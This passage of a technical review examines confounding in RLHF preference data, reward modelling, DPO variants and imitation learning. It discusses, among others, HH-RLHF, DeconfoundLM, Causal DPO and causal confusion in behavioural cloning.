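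Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) report in *Author Correction* that 7,004 of the headline tests (22%), from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, were probably not properly randomized. Matias (2024) recounts how a researcher noticed that some arms of the same test had received unequal numbers of visitors. Most likely, a cache (a system that stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic) fetched a page with one headline and served it to everyone until the copy expired. Headlines then ran one after another instead of side by side, so the time of a visit could influence both which headline a visitor saw and whether they clicked. Researchers could detect this form of confounding by counting visitors only because they knew the expected proportions, which are not available for an ordinary log.

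Matias and colleagues advise leaving those tests out of causal analyses. Loghmani describes filtering that starts from all 32,487 tests and does not mention this exclusion. The effect is probably modest, since the research teams that reran their analyses without the suspect tests found no material change. But Loghmani's test set consists of pairs with significant differences, which faulty assignment can produce even between equally good headlines.

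### Why the logged validation data chose too weak a penalty

To stop the scoring layer from fitting noise, Loghmani added a penalty of λ times the sum of the layer's squared weights. A larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. Researchers usually choose λ by holding back part of the data and checking which value predicts it best. The best λ was 18,000 on held-back data from the imitation log and 50,000 on the randomized pairs.

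Held-back log data can reveal patterns that arose by chance in the training data, but not confounding, which is present in every part of the log. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, calls cross-validation pointless for choosing the regularization penalty in this situation. Suppose headlines with some feature get 2 more clicks per thousand views, but the feature causes only 1 of them and the other comes from the season in which editors favoured the feature. Predicting 2 extra clicks works best on any portion of the log. A penalty strong enough to halve the estimate to 1 would give the causal effect, but cross-validation would not select it because it predicts the log less well.

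Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, worked out the general case for linear models. If b stands for the causal coefficients and c for what confounding adds, regression on unlimited data learns b + c. They measure the strength of confounding by

ζ = ⟨c, b + c⟩ / ‖b + c‖²

With a single feature, ζ is the share of the learned coefficient that is spurious, so it is 0.5 in the example above. When ζ is between 0 and 1, the best penalty for causal prediction is stronger than the best penalty for predicting the logged outcomes, and it grows with ζ. At 1 or above, the best causal penalty is infinite, so the learner would do better to ignore the data. When ζ is negative, because confounding hides part of a real effect, the causal penalty should be weaker than the predictive one. Vankadara and colleagues regard the range from 0 to 1 as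 the most relevant in practice, since ζ falls there if the causal and confounding coefficients are unrelated.

This theory fits the Upworthy result only loosely. It concerns squared error, while AUC depends only on how the headlines are ranked, and shrinking all the weights by the same factor would not change the ranking. A stronger penalty improves the ranking only because it suppresses some directions in the model's representation more than others. Loghmani found evidence that the suppressed directions included seasonal ones. As λ increased, the correlation between the model's average prediction for each month and that month's actual click rate rose and then fell, and the ranking was best at a λ well above the point where the correlation fell.

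Part of the mismatch may be unrelated to confounding. Validation measured errors in click rates across different stories, while the final test measured the ranking of headlines for one story. These two tasks could require different penalties even if every headline in the log had run under identical conditions.

Larger models needed a larger penalty, λ. When Loghmani held λ fixed, accuracy rose with model size and then fell as the bigger models overfitted. A larger model gives the scoring layer more features, and with only 7,285 examples, there are more ways to combine them to detect the month or the subject. Comparing models at the same λ is imperfect because λ acts on the weights, so its effective strength depends on the scale of the features, which can differ between models. When each model was tuned separately, the larger ones did better with both experimental and logged data, but the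 gap between the two stayed about the same at every size.

The practical remedy is to choose the penalty on a small set of randomized comparisons even if all the training data comes from logs. Jin and Syrgkanis do something similar when they combine a large log with a small experiment: cross-validation on the experimental side decides how much weight the log-trained predictor gets. (An experiment of this sort can also help set the limit Λ in a sensitivity analysis.)

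### A simulated confounder

Loghmani could not test a correction on the forum or headline data, because nobody knows how much of the difference between weeks or months is spurious. If Upworthy hired better writers in the spring, then subtracting the spring average would also subtract their skill. The third study therefore uses real sports articles from a Microsoft news dataset but invents the audience's response:

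y = s(T) + 0.1p + ν

Here y is the recorded performance of headline T, s(T) is its sentiment score from an automatic classifier, p is the popularity of the topic and ν is random noise. By assumption, more cheerful wording makes a better headline, and popularity adds clicks that aren't due to the wording.

In the "orthogonal" setting, popularity is unrelated to sentiment. Popularity equals 1 if the headline names a West Coast team, 2 for a Central team and 3 for an East Coast team, plus noise. Naming an East Coast team is thus associated with an extra 0.3 in performance. Sentiment is still credited correctly on average, but a model can also increase its reward by mentioning teams.

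In the "entangled" setting, popularity also falls by 10.5 for each unit of sentiment, to represent sad events that draw a crowd. Substituting this into the first equation gives

y = −0.05 s(T) + 0.1 × (team score) + noise

The true effect of sentiment is +1, but performance in the log falls slightly as sentiment rises, because confounding introduces a negative bias slightly larger than the effect.

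Loghmani trained reward models on these scores, used reinforcement learning to train SmolLM2 to write headlines that the reward models rated highly, and measured the results on 3,000 new articles. The figures are averages over five training runs, except for the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

| Training signal | Sentiment, orthogonal | Sentiment, entangled | East Coast teams named, entangled |
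|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.476 | 0.476 | 613 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 | 466 |
| Recorded performance | 0.727 | 0.493 | 1,119 |
| Performance, with popularity in the prompt | 0.802 | 0.494 | 845 |
| Performance, with popularity in the final layer | 0.822 | 0.521 | 808 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 0.850 | 490 |

In the orthogonal setting, confounding only partly distorted what the model learned from naive training on recorded performance. In the entangled setting, the naively trained model learned almost nothing about sentiment and nearly doubled its mentions of East Coast teams, although that count varied widely between runs. DeconfoundLM, Loghmani's correction, gave results close to those of training on the true signal in both settings.

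The simulation's equations compute popularity from the headline's own words, but according to the accompanying explanation, events determine both the popularity and the headline. If the equations are taken literally, writing a sadder headline would make the topic more popular and bring in more clicks, and ignoring sentiment, as the naive model does, would be correct. Both readings produce identical data, so DeconfoundLM counts as the better method only because Loghmani stipulates that popularity comes from the event.

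### Correcting the scores with an instrument

DeconfoundLM estimates how much the confounder contributed to each outcome, subtracts that amount and trains the reward model on the remainder. In the simulation, this means estimating the popularity coefficient, 0.1, and computing y − 0.1p, which leaves sentiment plus noise. A simple regression of performance on popularity greatly underestimates this coefficient in the entangled setting, because popular topics have negative headlines and negative sentiment lowers performance.

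One way around this is to use an instrumental variable, or instrument, which shifts the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome. *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with airline tickets. Holidays raise both prices and demand, so higher prices can seem to increase sales. Fuel costs also change prices but don't give anyone a reason to travel, so if sales fall when fuel costs push ticket prices up, the higher prices are responsible.

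A valid instrument Z has to meet three conditions. It must be correlated with the cause, it must affect the outcome only through that cause, and it must not share causes with the outcome. In a linear model with one instrument, the effect is then

effect of p on y = Cov(Z, y) / Cov(Z, p)

Two-stage least squares generalizes this ratio. It first predicts the cause from the instrument, then regresses the outcome on the prediction.

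Loghmani doesn't say which variable served as the instrument, but the team's region would work in these equations. Articles about East Coast teams score 3 points higher on popularity than articles that name no team. If sentiment is equal in the two groups, the East Coast articles also score 0.3 higher on performance. Dividing 0.3 by 3 gives 0.1, the correct effect of popularity on performance.

Researchers usually use instruments to deal with confounders that nobody recorded. DeconfoundLM uses one only to measure the effect of a confounder that is in the data. The method multiplies each article's popularity score by 0.1 and subtracts the result, so it needs that score to be recorded. It therefore cannot correct for a truly unobserved confounder, such as the departing user's plans in the invented goodbye example.

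Giving the recorded popularity score to the reward model worked surprisingly badly. The outcome depends only on sentiment, popularity and noise, so regressing it on the first two should recover both effects without an instrument. Training probably did little to push the reward model toward this solution. Because the model could already read the headline, the score added information only about the random part of popularity, which affects performance less than the other noise does. Ignoring popularity reduced accuracy on the log only slightly but lost the whole effect of sentiment, so recording a confounder does not guarantee that a model will adjust for it properly.

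DeconfoundLM also assumes that the confounder's effect adds to the text's effect, and that no other hidden variable is correlated with the inputs. The first assumption would fail if fans of popular teams responded more strongly to cheerful headlines, because no single subtraction would then fit every article. DeconfoundLM does allow confounders to have real effects, whereas some other methods, including ODIN, which separates a response's length from its quality, train a reward that does not depend on the confounder at all. Loghmani objects that this is too strict for variables such as price, which does affect bookings. In a later version of the paper, Loghmani reports an objective score over 16% higher than that of ODIN and other baselines under entangled confounding, again in simulation.

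### Finding a valid instrument

Outside a simulation, a valid instrument is hard to find. Analysts can check from the data whether an instrument correlates with the cause, but they have to defend the other two conditions by argument. To measure the effect of an author's reputation on Stack Exchange votes, Dev and colleagues needed something that changes reputation without changing the quality of the current answer. They rejected the number of earlier answers, since practice may improve a writer, and chose the popularity of the questions that the author had answered before. A widely read question brings its answerers more votes and so more reputation. This instrument is still open to doubt, because skilled writers may be better at picking questions that will become popular.

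They also considered using the day of the week as an instrument for an answer's early votes, to learn how early votes influence later ones. They ruled it out because the day might affect later votes directly.

Estimates like theirs could improve vote-based preference data. A developer could subtract the estimated effect of badges from each answer's score before deciding which answer is preferred, much as DeconfoundLM subtracts popularity. This would correct for badges but not for unrecorded differences between the answers' authors.

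To handle those, a developer would need an instrument for the text. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) proposes randomly assigned response templates, which fix an answer's format independently of its content, but does not test the idea. Random assignment would ensure that the template shares no causes with the rating. The template would still have to affect ratings only through the answer's quality, and raters may like or dislike the format itself. A developer who can randomly assign templates could also randomly assign whole responses and compare the reactions directly.

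## Helpfulness and harmlessness ratings: when the rater's goal also shapes the prompt

Even when a developer samples responses at random, the people who write the prompts are often the ones who judge the answers. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, in this way. Its raters worked towards one of two goals, and the goal affected both what they asked the model and which answer they chose.

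### How Anthropic collected the two halves

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how one set of crowdworkers asked a model for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful of two replies. For the other half of the data, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, a practice known as red teaming, and chose the more harmful one. Developers then reverse these choices so that the less harmful reply counts as the winner.

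The chosen reply became part of the conversation, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations got worse. A rater's goal therefore shaped the later prompts as well as the opening one. Anthropic's researchers came to regret this design because they believed it had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have users mostly pick the more beneficial reply.

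Red-teamers could also choose topics within their own tolerance for risk, according to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). That tolerance may be another common cause of both the prompt and the rating, and the labels do not record it. Someone who is hard to shock might ask about more violent subjects and also judge the replies less severely.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar represent the situation with a causal graph in which the rater's goal or background has two arrows leaving it:

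goal → prompt → responses → rating
goal → rating

In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive replies full of jargon, and like detailed answers more than other people do. If a developer assigned prompts to raters at random, a rater's goal would no longer affect which prompts they got. Experts and laypeople would still disagree, but they would be judging replies to the same mix of questions.

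### Breaking the link between goal and prompt

No helpfulness rater in HH-RLHF judged replies to harmful requests, so the dataset can't show which reply such a rater would choose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, filled this gap with synthetic labels by asking GPT-3.5 to judge the helpfulness pairs for harmlessness and the harmlessness pairs for helpfulness.

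Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these extra labels to build six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, each split equally between the two goals. The sets differ in ρ, the share of comparisons in which the goal matches the prompt type. At ρ = 0.5 the goal is unrelated to the prompt type, and at ρ = 1.0 it always matches, as in the original data.

They trained three reward models on each set. All three received the rater's goal and Llama 3 8B's numerical summary of the text, but not the prompt type. The "base" model combined the goal and the text in a single network. The "multihead" model first converted the text into a shared representation, then scored it with a separate output layer for each goal.

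The "adversarial" model added a second network to the multihead design. This network tries to guess the goal from the shared representation, while the rest of the model learns to rank responses correctly and make the guess fail:

minimize (ranking loss − λ · guessing loss), with λ = 1

Goals and prompt types are correlated in the training data, so the model can keep the guesser from predicting the rater's goal only by removing signs of the prompt type from the representation. This is meant to keep the features that cause approval and discard those that only reveal which half of the data a conversation came from.

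The table gives accuracy on new comparisons in which the goal and the prompt type do not match.

| ρ | Mismatched training examples | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15,000 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.6 | 12,000 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 0.7 | 9,000 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.8 | 6,000 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.9 | 3,000 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

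The adversarial model is the most accurate at every setting except ρ = 1.0, where it comes last and all three models fall just below 55%. But its accuracy on matched comparisons rises from 66.3% at ρ = 0.5 to 68.4% at ρ = 1.0. A developer who tested only on data like the original would see this improvement and miss the model's failure on mismatched comparisons.

The first 3,000 mismatched examples raise the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 points, more than half the gain it gets from 15,000.

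These comparisons are harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 supplied the mismatched labels. When Siththaranjan and colleagues had it judge pairs by their original goal, it agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. A reward model that predicted human judgments perfectly might therefore score well below 100% on the mismatched test. Lowering ρ also puts more of GPT-3.5's labels into the training data, so some of the improvement may come from learning GPT-3.5's labeling patterns.

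### Why no architecture can replace missing overlap

At ρ = 1.0, the training data do not determine which responses raters would prefer in the mismatched test. For example, helpfulness raters might prefer detailed instructions for picking a lock, or they might prefer a refusal. Two reward functions that differ only on this point fit every recorded comparison equally well, so the training loss cannot be used to choose between them.

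The architecture then determines the answer by default. The adversarial design in effect assumes that a quality such as detail matters equally for every type of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example where this assumption would fail: the best length for a summary is shorter than the best length for a piece of creative writing. A model that had erased the type of task could not learn both preferences. Data with some overlap can correct a wrong assumption, but nothing can correct it at ρ = 1.0.

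This failure is a coverage problem and not unobserved confounding, since the models knew every rater's goal. The same paper has a second experiment in which coverage is thin but not absent. It uses UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses from 0 to 5 on several qualities. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the true reward as

r = ¼ · truthfulness + ¾ · instruction-following

and labelled each pair by which response had the higher reward. They varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated across 15,000 training pairs, then tested on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

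| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

When the same response in a pair is better on both qualities, any positive weights give the same winner, so the pair provides no information about the qualities' relative weight. Only opposed pairs, in which each response is better on one quality, provide that information. If the differences in scores follow a normal distribution, the share of opposed pairs is ½ − arcsin(correlation)/π, which is 50% at a correlation of 0, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third row of the table is close to ordinary practice.

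No hidden variable influences the labels here, and enough data would solve the problem at any correlation below 1. Part of the gap between the columns would remain even if the training correlation were zero, because the opposed qualities in these pairs partly cancel, so their rewards differ less and they are harder to rank.

### Causal DPO and its averaging step

Le and colleagues propose Causal DPO, a correction that needs no new data. It assumes that the record includes every confounder, which they take to be the rater's goal in HH-RLHF and the Reddit community in SHP. It uses backdoor adjustment, which computes the do() probability by averaging the preference over the values u of the confounder, weighting each value by how common it is overall.

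To build this into DPO, the method writes a value of u into the prompt, computes the usual loss, and averages over several values drawn at random:

L = −E[(1/K) Σ_k log σ(β log(π(y_w|x,u_k)/π_ref(y_w|x,u_k)) − β log(π(y_l|x,u_k)/π_ref(y_l|x,u_k)))]

In the main experiments, K is 2 for HH-RLHF, which covers both goals, and 4 for SHP, which has 18 communities.

A basic flaw in the published algorithm is that it trains on each label under goals the rater did not have. Suppose that 90% of the raters who judged a certain pair wanted a helpful reply, and 80% of them chose reply A. The other 10% wanted to avoid harm, and 20% of them chose A. In the log, A then wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the time. Backdoor adjustment with equal weight on the two goals should give 50%.

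Causal DPO attaches the same labels to the "helpful" and "harmless" versions of the prompt. A wins 74% of the time under both, so the best fit for each is 74%, and so is their average. With unlimited data, the method therefore learns the same preference as ordinary DPO. A proper adjustment would train on each label under the rater's actual goal, then average the predictions. It would also need overlap, which Le and colleagues do not list among their assumptions and which HH-RLHF lacks.

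The method nevertheless scored better than DPO in most of their tests. "Accuracy" below is how often the trained model ranked the preferred response higher on held-out pairs. "Win rate" is how often the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct preferred the trained model's response to the winning response in the dataset.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, Causal DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, Causal DPO |
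|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.4% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| HH-RLHF, TinyLlama-1.1B | 58.2% | 60.2% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 60.2% | 62.9% | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| SHP, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| SHP, TinyLlama-1.1B | 60.5% | 63.7% | 52.8% | 55.0% |
| SHP, Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 55.5% |

Every accuracy is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The gains on HH-RLHF would then be two to seven more correct pairs. The gains on SHP are larger and more likely to be real, but they are not evidence of less confounding, because the held-out labels come from the same log and contain the same confounding, as the validation data did in Loghmani's main study.

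The win rates are hard to interpret too. The judge compared replies only on helpfulness, even when the prompt came from a red-teamer. In one published example, the user wants help with a phishing scam. The Causal DPO model recommends finding password-cracking software online, and the judge counts this as a win. The win rates also depend heavily on which judge is used. For the largest model on SHP, Causal DPO's advantage over DPO was half a point with Qwen as the judge and 14 points with Mistral-7B.

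Any real gain could plausibly come from training the model on several versions of each prompt, which can reduce overfitting regardless of what the added words mean. Le and colleagues could test this by replacing the community names with random words. If the gains remained, the causal adjustment would not be responsible for them.

### Whose preferences the ratings describe

A more fundamental objection to treating the rater's goal as a confounder in HH-RLHF is that the goal cannot influence which replies appear at any given point in a conversation. The model samples both replies without access to the goal, except as the conversation reveals it. The ratings therefore measure the causal effect of each reply on the kind of people who write such prompts. Le and colleagues' derivation is consistent with this. They note that for HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO weights the goals by P(u | x), which depends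 on who writes the prompt and not on the replies.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar reach a different verdict because they count the prompt as part of the treatment, along with the two responses. Their version of the no-confounding condition fails when different people write different prompts. If the analyst instead holds the prompt fixed as background, the condition can hold. The practical difficulty is then transfer, because a developer wants to apply one group's preferences to another.

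Siththaranjan and colleagues found evidence for this view in reward models trained on the original data, which scored replies to harmful requests by harmlessness and other replies by helpfulness. The problem appeared only after the team used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite goal.

An assistant should arguably behave as those first reward models did. A correct backdoor adjustment with equal weights estimates what a rater with a randomly chosen goal would prefer, which few developers want to know. It would make the assistant worse, because harmlessness would get half the weight when a user wants help choosing a present for a niece, and helpfulness would get half the weight when a user wants advice on phishing.

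Transfer causes problems when people with different aims write similar prompts. A pharmacist who asks which drugs are dangerous in combination may sound like a red-teamer. If nearly everyone who asked such questions in the training data was probing for harm, the reward model has learned to prefer refusals, without any data on what a pharmacist would have chosen. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's results apply fully in this case. Developers need at least some cases in which people with one goal judge responses to the other group's prompts, and assigning prompts to raters at random would provide them.

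The objection is weaker for SHP, where people wrote the answers. But even there, the community is an odd choice of confounder, because both answers in a pair reply to the same Reddit post and so come from the same community. The community therefore can't explain why one answer beat the other. It can only affect how much readers value a trait such as formality. Causal DPO does not adjust for differences between the two writers, such as expertise or timing, which are more likely confounders.

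### Hidden context and the Borda count

Leaving a rater's goal out of the data would affect what a reward model learns even if the goal did not influence the prompt or the responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model. A confounder must also influence which response people see, so hidden context is the broader category.

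They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory:

BC(a) = average over responses b of P(a preferred to b)

The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses is equally likely to appear. A response then ranks highly if people often prefer it to many others, regardless of how strongly they care. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot asks students whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This slightly benefits the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

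The Borda count can also overrule a majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses and these results:

| Response | Average value to raters | Head-to-head results | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | Beats B 60% of the time and C 60% | 0.57 |
| B | 2.8 | Beats C 90% of the time | 0.60 |
| C | 2.0 | Loses to both | 0.33 |

A has the highest average value and beats each rival more than half the time, but B gets the highest fitted reward because it beats C so reliably. The fitted model gives B a 54% chance of beating A, although B actually wins only 40% of the time.

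This ranking depends on the logging policy. If the policy had rarely produced C, most comparisons would have been between A and B, and A would have ranked first. So the way responses are chosen for the log can change the learned preference, even when the choice is completely random and there is no confounding.

Comparisons also can't reveal how strongly people feel. Suppose half the raters gain 3 points from a response and half lose 1, for an average gain of 1 point. If half gained 1 and half lost 3 instead, there would be an average loss of 1 point. In both cases, the response would win half of its comparisons with a neutral alternative.

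Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters with different hidden contexts disagree. They tested the method on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into answering harmful requests. An ordinary reward model trained on the relabelled mixture of both goals scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its estimated range cut this to 13% in one version of the method, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

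The method detects disagreement but not confounding. In the invented goodbye example, users who were leaving and users who were staying differed in how freely they gave hearts, so an analyst could perhaps have seen signs of two groups in the ratings. But the analyst could not have learned from the ratings that the assistant said goodbye mostly to one group.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a model for recovering the missing context. It infers each rater's tastes from a few of that person's other choices and uses them to predict the next one. This requires a record of which labels came from the same person. The model could identify red-teamers whose role was not recorded, but it would not supply the missing data on how people who wanted help would judge red-teaming prompts.

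### Raters' working conditions

A rater's state of mind can change during a shift even if the assigned goal stays the same. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that prolonged exposure to distressing material could lead raters to favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. The evidence that such exposure strains workers comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that this strain changed a preference dataset.

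In their model, if a fraction f of judgments comes from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing a certain reply by δ, the overall probability of choosing it rises by f · δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a reply that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%. This raises the Bradley–Terry reward gap by 0.12. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of giving that reply are multiplied by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

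More labels would not remove the shift, because it is in the same direction each time. Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. Checking a reward model against held-out ratings would not reveal the problem if the same workforce supplied those ratings.

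Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this a "rater state confound", but it is not always confounding in the strict sense. When a company assigns the prompts and a model samples the replies, a rater's distress affects only the judgment. This is closer to measurement bias, because it would distort the ratings even in a perfect experiment. The rater's state becomes a confounder if it also influences what the rater asks, as when a tired red-teamer turns to milder topics.

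Surveys and informal feedback indicated that Anthropic's red-teamers enjoyed the work and did not experience significant negative emotions, which is some evidence against severe strain, at least in that project. But they could avoid topics that upset them, so their experience may not apply to workers who have to read whatever they are assigned.

The audit that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety cases. It measures features such as how early a reply offers validation and how many of its sentences offer validation compared with practical help. Their planned pilot compares three successive training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. The pilot could show that the measurements detect differences in emotional style, but not that raters' distress caused those differences. At the DPO stage, GPT-4o rather than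 people rated preferences for the newly generated comparisons.

A direct test would have to vary what raters experience. For example, a company could randomly assign raters to read either neutral or mildly upsetting conversations, then have everyone judge the same pairs of replies. Any systematic difference between the groups would be an effect of the earlier material. This study would need ethical review, but randomizing the order of ordinary work and enforcing breaks could provide similar evidence without exposing raters to more upsetting material.

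## Learning from demonstrations when the demonstrator knows more than the model

Before preference training, most language models learn to imitate example answers, or demonstrations. Demonstrations don't need ratings, so biased ratings cannot distort this training, but a demonstrator's choices can still depend on information missing from the record. Robotics researchers have studied this problem in behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict an expert's action from a record of the situation.

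### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, while the other sees only the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake only when the light is on. This network fails when it drives, because the light stays off until something else applies the brake. The second network can't see the light, so it learns to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

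De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by showing the learner the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks trained with and without this extra input all predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those with it either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse.

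They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where a network learned to drive with or without a record of the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Experts usually keep doing what they were just doing, so their past actions predict their next action well. Once the network is driving, the past actions are its own, including its mistakes.

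De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of the inputs, then tried different subsets in the task to find out which inputs to ignore. In the two control tasks, tens of attempts recovered most of the lost performance. Asking the expert about situations where different subsets led to different actions also helped in those tasks, but not in the Atari games. Both methods need new interaction because the recordings alone fit the wrong explanation as well as the right one.

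The learner in these experiments could see everything that mattered, since the pedestrian is visible with or without the dashboard. The problem is harder when the expert acted on information the learner never receives.

### When a model treats its own guess as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without the expert's information, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

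The model's predictions about the expert are correct, but it mistakenly applies them to its own choice, which contains no information about where the prize is. In causal notation, the model uses P(context | action) where it should use P(context | do(action)).

A second example from Ortega and colleagues shows how the mistake grows. A slot machine has five levers. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The model has learned all these rates but does not know which lever is best. Suppose it pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as though the expert had made it, then

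P(3 is best | pull 3, no win) = (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33%

If it treats the pull as an intervention, the expert's pulling rates of 0.6 and 0.1 drop out:

P(3 is best | do(pull 3), no win) = (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.75) = 8%

So conditioning on the pull makes the model more confident in lever 3 after a loss. Compared with any other lever, each pull multiplies the odds that lever 3 is best by 6, and each loss divides them by only 3. Every losing pull therefore doubles the odds:

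| Losses in a row on lever 3 | Belief that 3 is best, conditioning | Chance of pulling it next | Belief that 3 is best, intervening | Chance of pulling it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 27% | 8% | 14% |
| 5 | 89% | 54% | 0.1% | 10% |

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 pulls. With conditioning, the model settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs, while with intervening it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three.

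Ortega and colleagues argue that language models face the same problem because they condition on their own earlier words. Unlike people's words, these are not evidence about the speaker's intentions and circumstances. In an imagined conversation, a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then goes back to cheeseburgers. The example is an illustration, not a measurement, and they expect little harm where the user's words make the hidden context clear.

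The hidden context is a confounder. The model learns the recordings correctly, and the error appears only when it starts to act. In the invented goodbye example, by contrast, the model learned a wrong estimate of what people approve of.

### Going back to the expert

Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act and then having the expert, who knows the hidden context, show what they would do next. The learner trains on the expert's choice but continues from its own choice. During this training, the learner's own actions carry no information about the context, so it learns not to treat them as evidence about it.

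Recordings cannot provide this correction. If the learner pulls lever 3 where the recorded expert pulled lever 1, the recording does not show what reward lever 3 would have given. Switching to another recording that begins with lever 3 does not help, because a different lever may have been best on that occasion. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this problem.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested when the correction is necessary. They used a similar five-lever problem and varied how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong. After 2,000 pulls, the interactive learner matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information. The offline learner also matched the expert in some settings, but in others it repeated its first random pull indefinitely and was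 right only one time in five. A slight change in either error rate could make the offline learner fail where it had succeeded.

A short calculation explains this sharp boundary. Let p be the probability that the expert pulls the best lever, q the probability for each other lever, and ε the rate at which feedback is wrong. Once an offline learner has become convinced of a wrong lever, its own pulls strengthen that belief and the feedback weakens it. The belief sustains itself if

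(p − q) · ln(p/q) > (p + q) · (1 − 2ε) · ln((1 − ε)/ε)

With the expert in the example above (p = 0.6, q = 0.1), the learner reliably escapes only if the feedback is wrong less than about 14% of the time, and in the example it is wrong 25% of the time. For an expert who picks the best lever 96% of the time, the limit falls to about 1%. A more accurate demonstrator is harder to copy offline because the learner treats each action as stronger evidence. Swamy and colleagues also found that offline copying worked over a wider range of feedback noise when the expert made more mistakes.

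They also proved a more general result about long tasks. An interactive learner's average shortfall from the expert is at most its eventual error multiplied by the performance lost in recovering from a mistake, so early errors stop mattering. The corresponding limit for offline copying adds up the errors from every step, and in some problems the shortfall is that large. The interactive guarantee requires that the learner can eventually work out the hidden context from its observations and that early mistakes do no lasting damage.

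In one test with a simulated running robot, the expert knew the target speed, while the learner saw only whether the robot was running too fast or too slowly. Adding the last five steps to the learner's input made offline copying worse, even though they should have helped it infer the target. Adding them did not hurt performance with DAgger, an interactive method in which the expert labels the situations the learner gets into.

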